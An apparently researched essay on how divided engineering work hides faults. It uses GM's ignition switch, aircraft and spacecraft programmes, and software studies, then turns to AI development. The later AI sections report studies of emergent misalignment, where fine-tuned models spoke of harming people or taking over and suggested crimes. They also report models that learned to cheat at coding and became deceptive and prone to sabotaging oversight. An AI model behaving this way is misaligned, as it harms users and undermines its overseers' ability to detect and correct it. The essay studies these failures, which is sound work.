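In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began to recall Chevrolet Cobalts, Saturn Ions and other small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was being driven. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it. The engine then stalled, the steering and brakes lost their power assistance, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

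GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) traces the problem to 2002, when Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved it for production although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. The supplier, Delphi, had told GM about this. As with the orbiter, the trouble began with one part that did not meet its specification.

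Drivers were complaining about stalling by 2004, and GM's engineers investigated. They classified the problem as one of "customer convenience", since a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car, though with more effort. That classification allowed GM to reject a repair because of its cost. In 2005, GM considered several repairs, concluded that none had an acceptable business case, and instead sent dealers a bulletin about heavy key rings.

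According to Valukas, the engineers trying to fix the stalling did not know that a loose switch could also turn off the airbags, although other people at GM did. GM had designed the airbags to turn off when the key left the "run" position, which prevents them from inflating in a parked car. This is sensible if the switch stays where the driver puts it, but with a loose switch a car could stall, become harder to control and then crash without airbags.

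GM had several chances to connect the two facts. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash concluded that the ignition switch's position had probably kept the airbags from inflating. GM's legal department had his report on file that year, but the engineers studying airbag failures did not use it. Researchers at Indiana University also suggested the link in 2007. Both the trooper and the researchers were looking at a single wrecked car, and neither had to work across GM's departments.

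A change to the switch made the pattern even harder to see. In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a version that was harder to turn, but the part number stayed the same. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures occurred in older cars but not newer ones, and they could not explain why because their records showed the same switch in all of them. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who was killed in a Cobalt in 2010, explained the difference in 2013, when he compared switches from different years and found that the parts inside were different.

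Committees passed the issue among themselves for years without anyone taking responsibility for it. Employees told Valukas about the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Some also took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to, so a new investigator had little earlier work to build on.

The approaching launch of a new model may have made the switch harder to reject in 2002, but haste does not explain the failure to ask about the airbags over the next decade. Valukas criticised the lack of urgency. A deadline for deciding whether the defect was dangerous might have saved lives.

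### Did the Valukas report excuse the company?

Valukas found a pattern of incompetence and neglect, but no conspiracy to hide the defect and no evidence that any employee had knowingly traded safety for cost. He reported that the most senior executives learned of the problem only shortly before the recall. GM dismissed 15 employees. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the inquiry "the best report money can buy" and complained that it absolved senior management and denied deliberate wrongdoing. Other critics pointed out that GM had commissioned the report and that Valukas's law firm had worked for the company before.

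The critics were partly right. In September 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. It admitted that, from about the spring of 2012, it had failed to tell the safety regulator about a potentially deadly defect and had misled consumers. By then, some GM employees knew that the switch could disable the airbags. So for almost two years before the recall, the main problem was that people who knew about the danger concealed it or delayed acting on it.

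The settlement does not show that the same was true in 2005. If GM's engineers had understood then that stalling disabled the airbags, they would have had little reason to call stalling an inconvenience in writing. DeGiorgio's case is harder to judge. He testified in 2013 that he knew of no change to the switch, but he had signed a document approving the change in 2006, which he told Valukas he did not remember signing. If he was lying, he concealed the repair from his colleagues, but if he had forgotten, they should still have been able to find it in GM's records.

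Blaming fragmentation also suits any organisation that faces lawsuits, because ignorance spread across many departments sounds less culpable than a decision to keep selling dangerous cars. Investigators should therefore rely more on evidence from the time, such as the 2005 classification, than on what employees said afterwards.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Boundary that failed | Role of the schedule | Who already held the missing fact |
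|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Between Lockheed Martin's programmers and JPL's navigators | Possible but indirect, since the ground files still needed repairs after launch | Lockheed Martin had the wrong unit in its code, and JPL had the symptoms in its tracking data |
| Starliner, 2019 | Between phases of the mission that Boeing tested separately | Unclear | Probably the rocket's engineers for the clock; nobody is known to have spotted either fault before launch |
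| Starliner, 2024 | Between Boeing and its suppliers, and between Boeing and NASA | Strong, because a launch was nearly always close | Boeing and NASA both knew of the heat problem but did not fully understand it |
| GM ignition switch, to 2012 | Between the engineers handling the stalling, those who knew the airbags, and the lawyers | Weak after the original approval | Other GM engineers, the legal department's files and a state trooper |

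Some of the missing facts were harder to find than others. On the orbiter, the navigators and engineers found the unit error within two days of discussing it. At GM, the company failed for years to combine a fact about the switch with a fact about the airbags. With Starliner's thrusters, engineers needed new tests as well as better communication, since nobody yet had a full explanation.

Schedule pressure was clearly harmful only in the 2024 Starliner flight. At GM, divided work hid a hazard for years without such pressure. In such a large company, the lack of a deadline even made it easier for each committee to leave the problem to another.

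These cases also differ from the electric bus example, where the battery and charger each met their specifications. The orbiter's software and GM's switch did not meet theirs, and Starliner's propulsion system had failed to meet a basic requirement for years. In each case, dividing the work did more to let a mistake persist than to cause it. The same was true of the outdated safety analysis for MCAS on the 737 MAX. Stricter checks on individual parts would therefore have prevented some of these failures, although GM's engineers would not have learned from them how stalling affected a car's airbags.

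## How strong is the evidence beyond famous accidents?

Researchers have compared hundreds of interfaces in a jet engine, the subsystems of cars, and thousands of pieces of software, most of which never hurt anyone. They found fairly consistently that ordinary faults are more common where coordination is poor or where many people share the work. They did not show that dividing the work causes those faults, and none measured disasters.

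### Why accidents are a biased sample

Investigators examined the 737 MAX, the Mars Climate Orbiter, Starliner and GM's ignition switch only because something had gone badly wrong. Successful programmes rarely get this kind of inquiry, so it is hard to know whether their teams were any better connected.

Studying only disasters can cause selection bias, in which the choice of cases distorts the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 out of 1,000 large programmes divide their work badly. Ten programmes end in disaster, and nine of those ten are badly divided. Someone who reads only the ten accident reports may conclude that dividing work badly is dangerous. But the disaster rate is 1 per cent in both groups (9 out of 900 and 1 out of 100), so bad division makes no difference in this example.

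Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. It affects both which warnings investigators notice and how they judge an organisation. For example, a company's habit of keeping assumptions in separate documents looks reckless after a crash, but would look like a sensible division of labour if its aircraft had never crashed.

Reports on less famous accidents may instead understate the role of fragmentation. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, describe their earlier analysis of more than 370 incident and accident reports from aviation, railways and the car industry. Many of the reports, especially those about cars, contained nothing on subtle causes outside the investigators' budgets, powers or duties, and fragmentation could easily be one of those causes.

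A direct test would compare the accident rates of divided and well-integrated programmes, but disasters are too rare for this to work. If the true risks were 2 per cent and 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 programmes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Nobody can assemble that many airliner or spacecraft programmes. Researchers instead compare the parts of a single product and count problems that are more common than disasters.

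### Laying one grid over another

One method compares two grids. The first lists a product's parts along both sides, and an expert marks a cell if the part in that row depends on the part in that column. The second lists the teams in the same order, with a mark wherever the row's team asks the column's team for technical information. Cells marked only in the first grid show dependencies that the teams are not discussing directly.

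Here is the result for an invented electric bus whose brakes feed energy back into the battery.

| Team and its part | Battery | Charger | Cooling | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | – | Depends and asks | Depends and asks | Depends, doesn't ask |
| Charger | Depends, doesn't ask | – | Neither | Neither |
| Cooling | Depends and asks | Depends, doesn't ask | – | Asks only |
| Brakes | Depends and asks | Neither | Neither | – |

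The experts listed seven dependencies, and three of them (43 per cent) have no matching conversation. In one of these, the charger team didn't ask about the battery, which led to the fire in the earlier example. The cooling team also asks the brake team for information, although the experts listed no dependency there. Perhaps an engineer noticed that hot brakes warm a cooling pipe, and the conversation reflects an interface that the experts missed. The four cells marked "neither" may not be safe, because a dependency that nobody has listed or discussed would also be marked "neither".

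In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004) applied the method to the PW4098, a large airliner engine made by Pratt & Whitney, where Rowles worked. The engine had 54 components, each with its own design team. They interviewed experts about the dependencies between components and surveyed the teams about their conversations. They found 569 dependencies, of which 220 (39 per cent) had no matching conversation.

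These results also allow a rough test of Conway's law. Teams asked for information in 61 per cent of the cases where the experts had listed a dependency, but in only 3 per cent of the other cases, so the pattern of communication partly matched the design. Sosa and colleagues do not establish which influenced the other, though they believe the design mostly drove the conversations.

Teams did not discuss 28 per cent of the dependencies the researchers classed as strong, compared with 47 per cent of the weak ones. But the company had sorted its teams into eight groups, one for each major system of the engine, and 52 per cent of the dependencies between groups went undiscussed. For these dependencies, the researchers found no evidence that teams were more likely to discuss the strong ones than the weak ones. Engineers later explained that they had often mistaken strong dependencies on another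 group's parts for weak ones.

Modular design leaves fewer interfaces to watch but may make the remaining ones easier to miss. Missed dependencies were more common between self-contained systems, such as the fan and the turbines, than where one of the systems, such as the controls, ran through the whole engine. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for indirect links between components.

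The 39 per cent figure probably overstates how many dependencies nobody was watching. Within a group, teams often learned what they needed from a third team. The researchers also left out six integration teams, whose job was to make sure the engine worked as a whole and who talked to nearly everyone.

### Do missed conversations make a product worse?

Most of the weak dependencies that the engine's teams missed caused very small losses of performance or durability. Two missed strong dependencies caused major setbacks. In one case, excessive loads badly damaged parts during early tests, and engineers had to redesign the parts and rebuild the test engines. In the other, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered this until the first engines had entered service. Sosa and colleagues report large costs from these problems but no accidents.

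Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such gaps with a shared requirements document that teams had to update regularly, partly so that they would talk to one another. In two cases, teams followed the requirements and saw no need to meet. The document omitted some of the loads that passed between their parts, so nobody checked those loads, and problems followed. This is close to the pure interaction hazard of the bus example, because the problems came from following incomplete requirements.

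Yet the programme set new industry standards for speed and cost. Two major setbacks from 220 missed conversations is a rate of less than 1 in 100, although the researchers may not have listed every problem. Inquiries into disasters can't provide such a rate, because they start with the gap that did harm. The rate suggests that a successful programme can have many gaps and that most of them do little damage, but it comes from one engine at one company.

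Researchers have also looked for the effect of poor coordination in repair records. In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) studied vehicle development at a major car company. They compared each subsystem's warranty repairs with its "coordination deficit", their measure of mismatches between how a car's subsystems depend on one another and how its engineers communicate.

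Across 3,159 observations from the 2006 model year, a larger deficit went with more warranty incidents, even after allowing for the number of parts, engineers and design changes, the share of new parts, and the subsystem's earlier warranty record. If the two were unrelated, a result this strong would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The 2005 model year had shown the same pattern.

The effect was modest. The deficit ranged from almost zero to 0.29, and an increase of 0.1 was associated with about 0.24 more incidents, compared with an average of 4.5. The worst-coordinated subsystem would therefore have about 0.7 more incidents than the best-coordinated one, a difference equal to 16 per cent of the average. Poor coordination seems to be one of several sources of faults.

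Two other results in the same data are harder to explain simply. Subsystems that were moderately central in the network of dependencies had the most warranty problems, perhaps because engineers already watch the most central ones closely. Subsystems whose design changes ran later also had fewer incidents. Engineers who took longer over a change may have been more likely to get it right, but the data can't confirm this.

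Hopp told Reliable Plant, a trade publication, that managers attribute about 40 per cent of their quality problems to design, and that roughly 20 per cent of those design problems come from inadequate communication. Together, these figures imply that inadequate communication accounts for about 8 per cent of all quality problems. This estimate is rough because the 40 per cent is the managers' own impression, and a statistical association cannot show that a particular missed conversation caused a particular repair.

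### Can an organisation chart predict faults?

Software companies record who changed each piece of code and when, so researchers can study far more components than an engine has. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) used these records to study 3,404 binaries from Microsoft's Windows Vista. Binaries are the compiled files that make up the operating system, and these together contained more than 50 million lines of code.

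They described the organisation behind each binary with eight measures. These included how many engineers had edited it, how many of those engineers had since left Microsoft, how many edits it had received, and how many parts of the company had each made more than a tenth of the edits. Another measure was the lowest level of the hierarchy at which one person's staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits. The researchers took a lower level as a sign of clearer ownership, because a person there is closer to the code.

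The researchers used two-thirds of the binaries to build a statistical model that predicted which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release, then tested it on the rest. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits. They judged the model by its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, and its recall, the share of failure-prone binaries it identified. The organisational measures gave higher precision and recall than five other sets of information, including code complexity and the number of bugs testers had already found.

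In *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (2015), Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues repeated the study on part of another company's database software, with 1.5 million lines of code. They made predictions for 4,855 functions, which are much smaller units than binaries. The table compares the four kinds of information that both teams tested.

| Information used for the prediction | Vista, precision | Vista, recall | Database, precision | Database, recall |
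|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |

Organisational measures again predicted faults better than the amount of change to the code did, but bugs found before release were now the best predictor. Caglayan and colleagues think the smaller units are the most likely reason for this difference. Their results suggest that information about who wrote the code helps to predict faults but is not always the most useful predictor.

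It is also unclear how much of that information concerns divided work. Caglayan and colleagues point out that the number of engineers and the number of edits may just measure how much the code changed. Both were among the four measures that held up in their study, though the evidence for the number of edits was borderline. The measure closest to fragmentation, the number of separate organisations that contributed, did not hold up. It overlapped heavily with one that did, the share of a binary's or function's editors who worked under its main owner, so the data could not fully separate the two. The Microsoft researchers did not publish the weight of each measure in their model, so readers cannot tell from their paper which ones mattered most for Vista.

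The random splits are another reason for caution, because both teams tested their models on pieces of the same product they had used to build them. *Network versus Code Metrics to Predict Defects* (Premraj and Herzig, 2011) repeated a related Microsoft study that had predicted defects from the network of dependencies between pieces of code. With random splits of three open-source programs, the network measures again worked better than ordinary measures of the code. That advantage disappeared when they were used to predict faults in a later release or a different program. The organisational measures might lose their advantage in the same way, but neither team reported that test.

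### Many people or many places?

Physical distance between developers seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared Windows Vista components developed across several locations with components developed at one. According to Caglayan and colleagues, the two kinds differed negligibly in failures after release.

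The number of people involved may matter more than the distance between them. In *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination*, Herbsleb (2016) looks back on his research into delays at the telecoms company Lucent. Work spread over several sites involved more people than comparable work at one site, and the number of people strongly predicted delay, while the distance between sites was not directly linked to it. If the same is true elsewhere, moving everyone into one building will do little to reduce delays when just as many people have to agree.

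But adding people is not always harmful. In the car company's data, subsystems with more design engineers had slightly fewer warranty incidents, though the evidence was weak. A subsystem with too few engineers may have faults because nobody has time to check it, in which case the cause is understaffing rather than fragmentation.

### Problems with cause and effect

None of these researchers could assign teams or organisation charts at random. A difficult component may need more engineers, depend on more of its neighbours and break more often, even if everyone communicates perfectly. Poor quality can also change who works on a component. If testers find many bugs in a binary, managers may send engineers from other departments to fix it, and the records will then show a large, mixed group of editors alongside poor quality.

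Gokpinar and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by controlling for each subsystem's earlier warranty record. A subsystem that always gives trouble would have had many repairs in the earlier year too, so its usual difficulty should not explain the whole result. Theirs is therefore the best evidence among these studies that coordination itself matters, though it can't rule out that a new difficulty made a subsystem both harder to coordinate and more likely to fail.

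A single grid also doesn't show changes over time. In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, Cataldo and Herbsleb criticise earlier theories of modular design for treating coordination as static. If the charger team had asked once about the battery's heating rate, a grid would still count that dependency as covered after the battery team switched cells.

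As in the studies of schedule pressure, the main limitation is that evidence about common faults may not apply to rare disasters. A fault that appears once in a million trips may not affect a count of warranty incidents. The engine's shortened component life is more relevant to safety, because a missed conversation left a critical part overloaded in engines already in service. But this is a single example, drawn from interviews after the event, so it has some of the same weaknesses as an accident report.

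### What safety engineers report

Surveys can include people whose projects never had an accident. Gleirscher and Nyokabi analysed answers from 124 people who work on safety-critical systems. Decisions about safety depended mainly on expert opinion and on "project memory", or what people know from the project so far. This can work well in a small, stable team, but in a divided project the result depends on which experts someone thinks to ask and whether the people who know the project's history are still there.

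The survey found no evidence that safety is typically a matter of weighing costs against benefits. This is weak evidence against cost-cutting as the usual explanation for hazards, because the respondents were safety specialists, who may not be present when managers set budgets.

Gleirscher and Nyokabi also describe other researchers' work on change impact analysis, in which engineers work out how a design change affects safety. In 14 interviews, practitioners said that the amount of information overwhelmed them and that they struggled to trust and update earlier analyses. A separate survey of 97 practitioners found that they lacked adequate tools. Boeing's safety assessment for MCAS went out of date in much the same way, so that failure was probably not unique to Boeing.

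Sadik and colleagues' 2026 survey of student rover teams found similar trouble with late or missing updates. All of these surveys collected people's opinions of their own work, and none checked those opinions against project records. But they do show that engineers notice coordination problems and outdated analyses without an accident to prompt them.

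## Why might AI development be more exposed, or less?

Companies that build large AI models divide the work among many teams but can't divide the model in the same way, so a change that one team makes for its own purposes can alter the model's behaviour in areas that belong to other teams. But a developer can test a whole model far more cheaply than Boeing can test an aircraft, and can often withdraw a bad version within days. These advantages help much more with common, easily recognised faults than with rare faults or ones that nobody thought to look for.

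### How an AI developer divides its work

In initial training, a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers then shape its behaviour with examples and reward signals. Companies divide this work between teams differently, but someone has to do each part.

| Work | What it contributes | What it depends on |
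|---|---|---|
| Data | Documents and worked examples for training | Earlier models, which may have written some of the examples |
| Initial training | The model's general abilities | The data, and enough computing power |
| Post-training | Tone, obedience to instructions, refusal of harmful requests | Reward signals, which may serve several different goals |
| Evaluations and safety research | Tests of what the model can and will do | Knowledge of what has changed since the last version |
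| Infrastructure | The computers and software that train and run the model | Plans for the size and use of the model |
| Product | Instructions, tools, filters and limits on accounts | How the model behaves once these are in place |
| Outside testing | An independent check | Access to the version the company will release |

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of these kinds of work combined in one model. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. No one intended this, but the signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and did so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI later checked. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of all other responses.

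OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on. But as training continued, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with the personality off as with it on. OpenAI's explanation is that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when the company reuses the model's own answers as examples. It found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the training data for a later model, GPT-5.5.

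The goblins were harmless, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone knew about the side effect and failed to pass it on. By the earlier three-part test, this was therefore a technical surprise rather than fragmentation. A change meant for one setting affected all the others.

### Every change acts on the same numbers

Training a model adjusts its parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its output. The team working on coding usually adjusts the same parameters that produce medical advice.

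A model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose its coding output is *a* + *b* and its medical output is *a*. If *a* starts at 3 and *b* at 1, the coding output is 4 and the medical output is 3. The medical team wants its output to stay at 3, but the coding team needs its own to be 6. Ordinary training adjusts each parameter according to how strongly it affects the coding output. Both affect it equally, so each rises by 1, which brings the coding output to 6 but also moves the medical output to 4.

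Leaving *a* alone and raising *b* to 3 would have been a harmless solution. Training would have found it if the coding team had included some medical examples. So the damage can be prevented, but only if somebody knows that a medical requirement matters to a coding task.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and eight other Google engineers, described this problem in simpler systems and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the usual values of one input change, the model may come to rely more or less on all its other inputs. The paper applied the same rule to training settings and data selection.

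Software engineers normally control such effects by dividing a program into modules and writing down what each must do. Sculley and colleagues point out that people turn to machine learning precisely when they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. That leaves no full description to divide among teams.

Some connections between systems are also invisible. An "undeclared consumer" is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. If those people change the model, even to improve it, they may damage a system they don't know about. According to the article, engineers naturally use the most convenient signal, especially when working against a deadline. Sculley and colleagues reported their experience and did not measure how often any of this caused trouble.

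### A better part that made the whole worse

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on the kind of system a self-driving car might use. One model estimated depth from a pair of camera images, and two others used its estimates, one to detect cars and the other to detect pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with one that had a lower average error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28), then retrained both detectors to work with it.

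They did this with two detector designs and scored each out of 100. The last column gives the score with perfect depth information.

| Detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

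Three of the four scores fell. The score for cars probably fell because most of them were far away, and the new depth model was better at close range but worse at a distance. The depth model's test gave too much weight to close-range accuracy for this job.

The pedestrian result had a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better. But the detector had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now less clear. When the researchers trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model outperformed the old one in both designs.

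In a company, the depth team would have met its target and had no reason to look further. This is close to the interaction hazard of the electric bus, except that anyone who ran the detectors could easily see the loss. In the final column, perfect depth helps every detector a great deal, so better parts usually help, and the trouble came from which errors the new model removed.

### Emergent misalignment

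Wu and colleagues could diagram which model fed which, but the connections inside a single large language model are much harder to trace. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a small set of 6,000 requests for programming help, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes talked of harming people or taking over the world in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and did not see it in versions trained on secure code.

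The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original 20 per cent figure came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

OpenAI's own researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), and also produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, a model suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health answers, or 75 per cent of the code answers, were bad.

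Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters during its initial training, some of them malicious. In their account, training on bad examples strengthens a malicious character because that character makes bad answers more likely, and the model also takes on the rest of the character's behaviour. They found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to such characters, and strengthening or weakening these patterns increased or reduced the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four models with publicly available parameters. They traced the patterns to web pages about villains, domination and harmful acts.

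Other researchers doubt that the effect is so orderly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two competing explanations, one based on the intent that the training data implies and the other on the training process. It also cites evidence that scores for the same answers shift substantially with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that apparently minor features of the data, such as response length, could change the result.

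Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 other models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. That threshold is little reassurance to developers, because the most powerful models tend to be large, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two affected models, had learned 93 per cent of its coding task by step 8 of 40 in one training run, and up to then it was no more misaligned than a version trained on secure code. Its behaviour deteriorated soon afterwards. In five of seven cases of misalignment, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. But when work is divided between teams, a coding team that watches only its coding score has no reason to stop at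 step 8, because the warning appears only in answers to questions outside coding.

These experimenters put the bad answers in on purpose, and one small group did all the work, so the results are not direct evidence about organisations. More realistic training had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding problems, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that a narrow change can affect unrelated behaviour, but poor evidence of how often a company's ordinary training does this.

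### What people on AI teams report

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and two co-authors interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations about how they divide the work of building products with machine learning. Thirteen organisations developed the model first, and another 13 started with the product. Only two developed both in parallel, and the researchers report fewer problems there.

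Teams that built models often worked from vague goals and rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. Several interviewees said their responsibility ended when they delivered an accurate model. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole system either, and at most tested it informally. Each team could therefore finish its own work without anyone checking how the parts worked together.

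At one company, the product and model teams had different assumptions about what input the model would receive, and they worked this out only late, after much discussion. Elsewhere, the owners of a data source changed it without telling the people whose model relied on it.

Separate teams weren't the only cause of data scientists' isolation. At one organisation, a single team of eight built everything, yet its one data scientist still felt isolated. The researchers found data scientists working alone in every kind of structure. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, 2024) describes an earlier study in which tension between the two groups delayed production.

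*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), a smaller study that deals directly with safety, draws on interviews with eight people whose work involved possible harm from AI systems. One systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they thought its members weren't "technical enough". Another interviewee said that colleagues left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title." In both cases, a difference in status hindered communication about safety, as a division between departments might have.

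Martelaro and colleagues also heard that smaller companies often considered hazards in individual models but ignored those in the larger product. Some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards at all, because knowing about them might make the company culpable. This is closer to concealment than to fragmentation, because a company that avoids learning about a hazard has no information about it to share.

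Both studies give a fair picture of how AI teams lose sight of the whole product, but their evidence about the companies that now build the largest models is dated and indirect. Only six of Nahar and Lewis's 28 organisations were big technology companies, which usually had clearer responsibilities. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, to get their eight interviews. All the interviews in both studies predate ChatGPT.

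### Release pressure and overlapping versions

Interviewees in both studies described pressure to release. Some of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees had released models they considered substandard because they ran out of time, although one described postponing or cancelling a release instead. One of Martelaro's interviewees had developed a new hazard analysis method and tried to introduce it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's timetable. Another said safety analysis is never really finished, because by the time a reviewer reaches the end, the system has changed and the review has to start again.

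All of these accounts are anonymous, so no company has had a chance to answer them. There is a dated record, however, of OpenAI's models overusing the word "goblin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent, but the rise did not seem alarming. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4. In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and it also removed the reward behind the habit and filtered the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and the new model had the same habit. OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress it.

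This is concurrent development across versions of a model. OpenAI doesn't say that a deadline was responsible, and few managers would delay a new model because the current one mentions goblins too often. The same overlap would matter more if the habit were dangerous, because a fault can reach the next model through training data before anyone has explained it in the current one.

Frequent releases also strain outside reviewers. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage objects to outside checks that begin only when a launch is near and leave time only for a rapid analysis. He compares this approach to whack-a-mole. Such checks may also miss systems that a company uses internally and never launches. His argument is about reviews in general, and he gives no examples of specific rushed launches.

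### When AI agents write the code

If AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, write most of a company's code, its engineers may understand that code less well. Programmers learn a piece of software's assumptions by writing it, including many that they never record, and other people can ask them about those assumptions later. Somebody who only approves an agent's work may know that it passed its tests but not why it works. There might then be facts that matter for safety that nobody in the company knows, even if every team talks to every other.

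This worry is plausible, but the 2026 evidence for it is indirect. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting faked medical images that repeatedly proposes and adopts changes to itself. In one round it accepted seven changes, each safe on its own. Together they reversed the balance of its decisions, so that it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes, and ten more rounds did not repair this.

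Seven changes can form 120 different groups of two or more, and checking each change by itself tests none of these combinations. The same is true when human programmers make the changes. But agents can propose changes faster than people can, and if reviewers respond by approving them in batches, the combinations get less attention. The experiment involved one detector and did not measure anyone's understanding, so it supports only the part of the worry about combined changes.

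AI can also restore some of the knowledge it removes. OpenAI identified the reward responsible by using Codex to compare answers with and without the creatures. Such help with safety analysis, which a later section considers, works best when somebody has already noticed a problem, as in this case.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

The most important difference is that a developer can test a finished model as a whole. Boeing tested Starliner's flight in segments, partly because a complete simulation took so long, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein graded over a million model responses for a single study. A test of the complete system would also have caught the problem Wu and colleagues found, whichever team caused it.

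Cheap tests reduce the risk from frequent faults more than the risk from rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A service that gives a million responses a day would produce about 100 dangerous ones.

Tests also detect only the problems they were designed to detect. The models that learned to cheat at coding scored zero on Wang and colleagues' main test for misalignment, and only other tests revealed their deception. A repair can also make the remaining misalignment harder to detect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but some misalignment still appeared in certain contexts, including entirely harmless ones. A team that repeated its original test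 might conclude that the fault had gone.

It isn't always clear what counts as the whole AI system. Brundage notes that a product such as ChatGPT includes filters, tools, account limits and hidden instructions as well as the model, and the company can change any of these without retraining the model. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, it reported different results for different amounts of computing power. So an evaluation team might thoroughly test the model in a form that no customer uses.

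A second difference is that a company can withdraw a faulty AI system quickly. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in 2025 (see the next section), whereas the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX until a second aircraft had crashed. Fast withdrawal reduces risk when the harm is gradual and visible. It helps much less if a single answer could do great damage, or if the company has published the model's parameters, because it can't recall other people's copies. The company also has to notice the fault, and only 11 of the 28 organisations in Nahar and Lewis's study collected any data on how their systems performed in use.

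Repairs can be quick too. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code to 0.1 per cent by briefly training it on secure code. Training on correct health advice reduced it almost as far, to 0.5 per cent, but left the model more likely to write insecure code, which suggests that this training had partly hidden the fault. *An Emergent Mirage* gives another reason for caution, because most of the almost immediate recovery it reports depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data.

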